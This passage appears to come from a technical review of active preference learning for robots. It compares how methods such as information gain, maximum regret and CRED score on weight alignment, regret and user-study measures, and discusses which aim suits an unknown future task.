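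The text result also shows that a rule does not always score best on its own measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the rule looks only one question ahead, or because some measures suit certain tasks better.

### Recent comparisons

*Improving through Interaction* did find a reversal with a third score, quality, which concerns the user's experience during learning. Quality is the average true reward of the trajectories the robot shows in its queries. The paper proposes CMA-ES-IG, which samples trajectories near those the user has ranked highly and shows a varied selection of them. With four features in the artificial task, information gain had better average alignment than CMA-ES-IG (0.928 compared with 0.882) and lower regret (0.116 compared with 0.265). CMA-ES-IG still showed significantly better trajectories, as it did in every other setting.

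Information gain favours trajectories that score equally under the current estimate but have very different features. In the artificial task, such trajectories lie at right angles to the estimated weights, so once the estimate is accurate, their true reward is close to zero. The user may therefore see no improvement in the robot's suggestions even as its estimate improves.

Tung and colleagues report one accuracy score for CRED, which designs an environment along with each pair of trajectories and picks the combination by information gain. The average correlation between true and learned rewards reached 0.998 in a lunar landing task, 0.979 in a tabletop task and 0.906 in navigation. CRED beat both its main competitors in all three tasks.

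The CRED paper computes this correlation over a grid of feature values, not over trajectories that the robot can follow. On a full grid, every combination of values occurs equally often, so the features are uncorrelated and the score is the cosine between the weight vectors after each weight is scaled by how much its feature varies. This corrects for units but does not account for which trade-offs the environment offers. In the car example, progress and risk both have a range of 9, so Estimate A would score 0.996 on such a grid, the same as its alignment, but its correlation over the four available trajectories is only 0.60. CRED's high scores are therefore evidence about its weights, and only indirect evidence about the robot's behaviour.

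In the user study with 25 people, the order of CRED's competitors depended on the measure:

| Method | Median correlation, tabletop | Median correlation, navigation | Ease of comparison (out of 7) | Mental workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 | 1.83 |
| Random movements in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 | 2.67 |
| Variations on the current best policy | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 | 2.33 |

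CRED ranked first on every measure, though its lead over random movements in tabletop accuracy was not statistically significant. Random movements produced more accurate rewards than variations on the current best policy, but participants found them harder to compare. In the simulated navigation task, random movements in random environments had been competitive with CRED, but that result did not show how hard they would be for people to judge.

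The direct evidence on behaviour comes from the earlier paper on the method, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, which trained in one grid world and tested in others. Policies based on CRED's learned rewards lost 0.7% of the attainable reward on average, compared with 4.4% for random movements and 6.3% for variations on the current best policy. CRED's policies also chose the right action in 98% of states, compared with 92% and 93%. The other two methods rank in opposite order on the two scores, but their results varied so much from run to run that this could easily be chance. CRED's lead over them was statistically significant on both scores.

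In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues score only behaviour. They average the true reward of the 20 top-ranked trajectories out of about 10,000, then divide by the range of true rewards in the test set. Like regret, this score depends on the robot's top choices, but it needs no planner.

The robot starts from demonstrations in which a simulated teacher neglected one or two features. The standard learner keeps all the information about the weights from these demonstrations. The new learner discards the information about the neglected features and learns their weights from comparisons. This raised the score by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, across 20 configurations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one configuration.

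Both learners pick queries by information gain, so comparing them tests the effect of their starting beliefs. (The paper also tests random queries and a rule that targets only the neglected features.) Without an alignment score, we can't tell whether the new learner's weights were also more accurate. A learner can rank good trajectories first with inaccurate weights, so good rankings don't show that it recovered the true reward, which is how the paper describes its results.

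In the same paper's real-robot example, a robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen and was supposed to keep away from the stove. When the demonstrations had neglected the stove, the learners' scores differed greatly, but some of their movements looked much more alike than their scores. The feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the edge of the stove and still score well. No comparison of learned and true weights could reveal this problem, because both use the same feature.

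### When the next task is unknown

A learner that aims at behaviour can ignore a weight only if it knows that the weight won't matter. If roadworks rule out Careful after the robot has asked its one question in the car example, the order of the two rules reverses:

| Mean regret over the four users | Information gain | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| All four trajectories available | 0.15 | 0 |
| Without Careful | 0.075 | 0.25 |

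The loss under maximum regret comes from the user with a progress weight of 1. The question about Careful and Fast left the robot with an estimate of 0.5, which was good enough to choose Careful. When Careful is unavailable, the robot picks Detour, but this user would prefer Steady. Under information gain, the robot had asked about Detour and Steady, although the answer seemed less useful at the time.

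The main argument for still trying to recover the true weights is that a close approximation of them carries over to a different set of available policies, while a bound on regret for one set generally does not. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this argument for a different problem, choosing a policy for allocating donor hearts.

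The same paper points out a case where the two aims coincide. Suppose the true weights u and the learned weights û have length 1 and no negative entries, and the available options are all the feature vectors of this kind. The best option for the user is then u itself, with a reward of 1, and the robot picks û. Therefore

regret = 1 − u · û = ½‖u − û‖²

For this set of options, regret equals 1 minus the alignment, and regret below ε²/2 guarantees that the learned weights are within ε of the true weights. Learning the weights is therefore the same as minimising regret for a robot that might face any trade-off between the features, but a robot that faces only a few trade-offs can keep regret low without learning the weights as accurately.

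*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that errors in the weights also matter if researchers interpret the weights as how important each feature is to the person. The paper scores weight recovery separately from regret. It computes both the average regret and the worst regret over all possible inputs. Including the worst case seems sensible whenever the future task is uncertain.

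Whether choosing questions to learn the weights leads to worse behaviour depends on the number of features and how many questions the user will answer. In Driver and in the slider experiment, information gain ended with about the same behaviour as maximum regret and more accurate weights, so an experimenter who didn't know the next task would have had good reason to prefer it. In Mobile, ten answers could not have determined 19 weights under any rule for choosing questions, and information gain led to worse routes than maximum regret without learning the weights any better.

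A robot's designers usually know something about its future tasks, if not the exact one. They could use Ellis and colleagues' formula with trajectories from a range of likely tasks, or ask questions in varied environments as CRED does. They could also use maximum regret to search several task instances at once for reward weights that would lead to poor behavior if confused with each other.

None of these studies tests the argument directly. In 2020, Wilde and colleagues measured how well each error predicts behaviour in new scenarios, but they used randomly generated estimates. Settling the question would require training with information gain and with maximum regret on the same instances, then comparing the two methods' regret on new instances.
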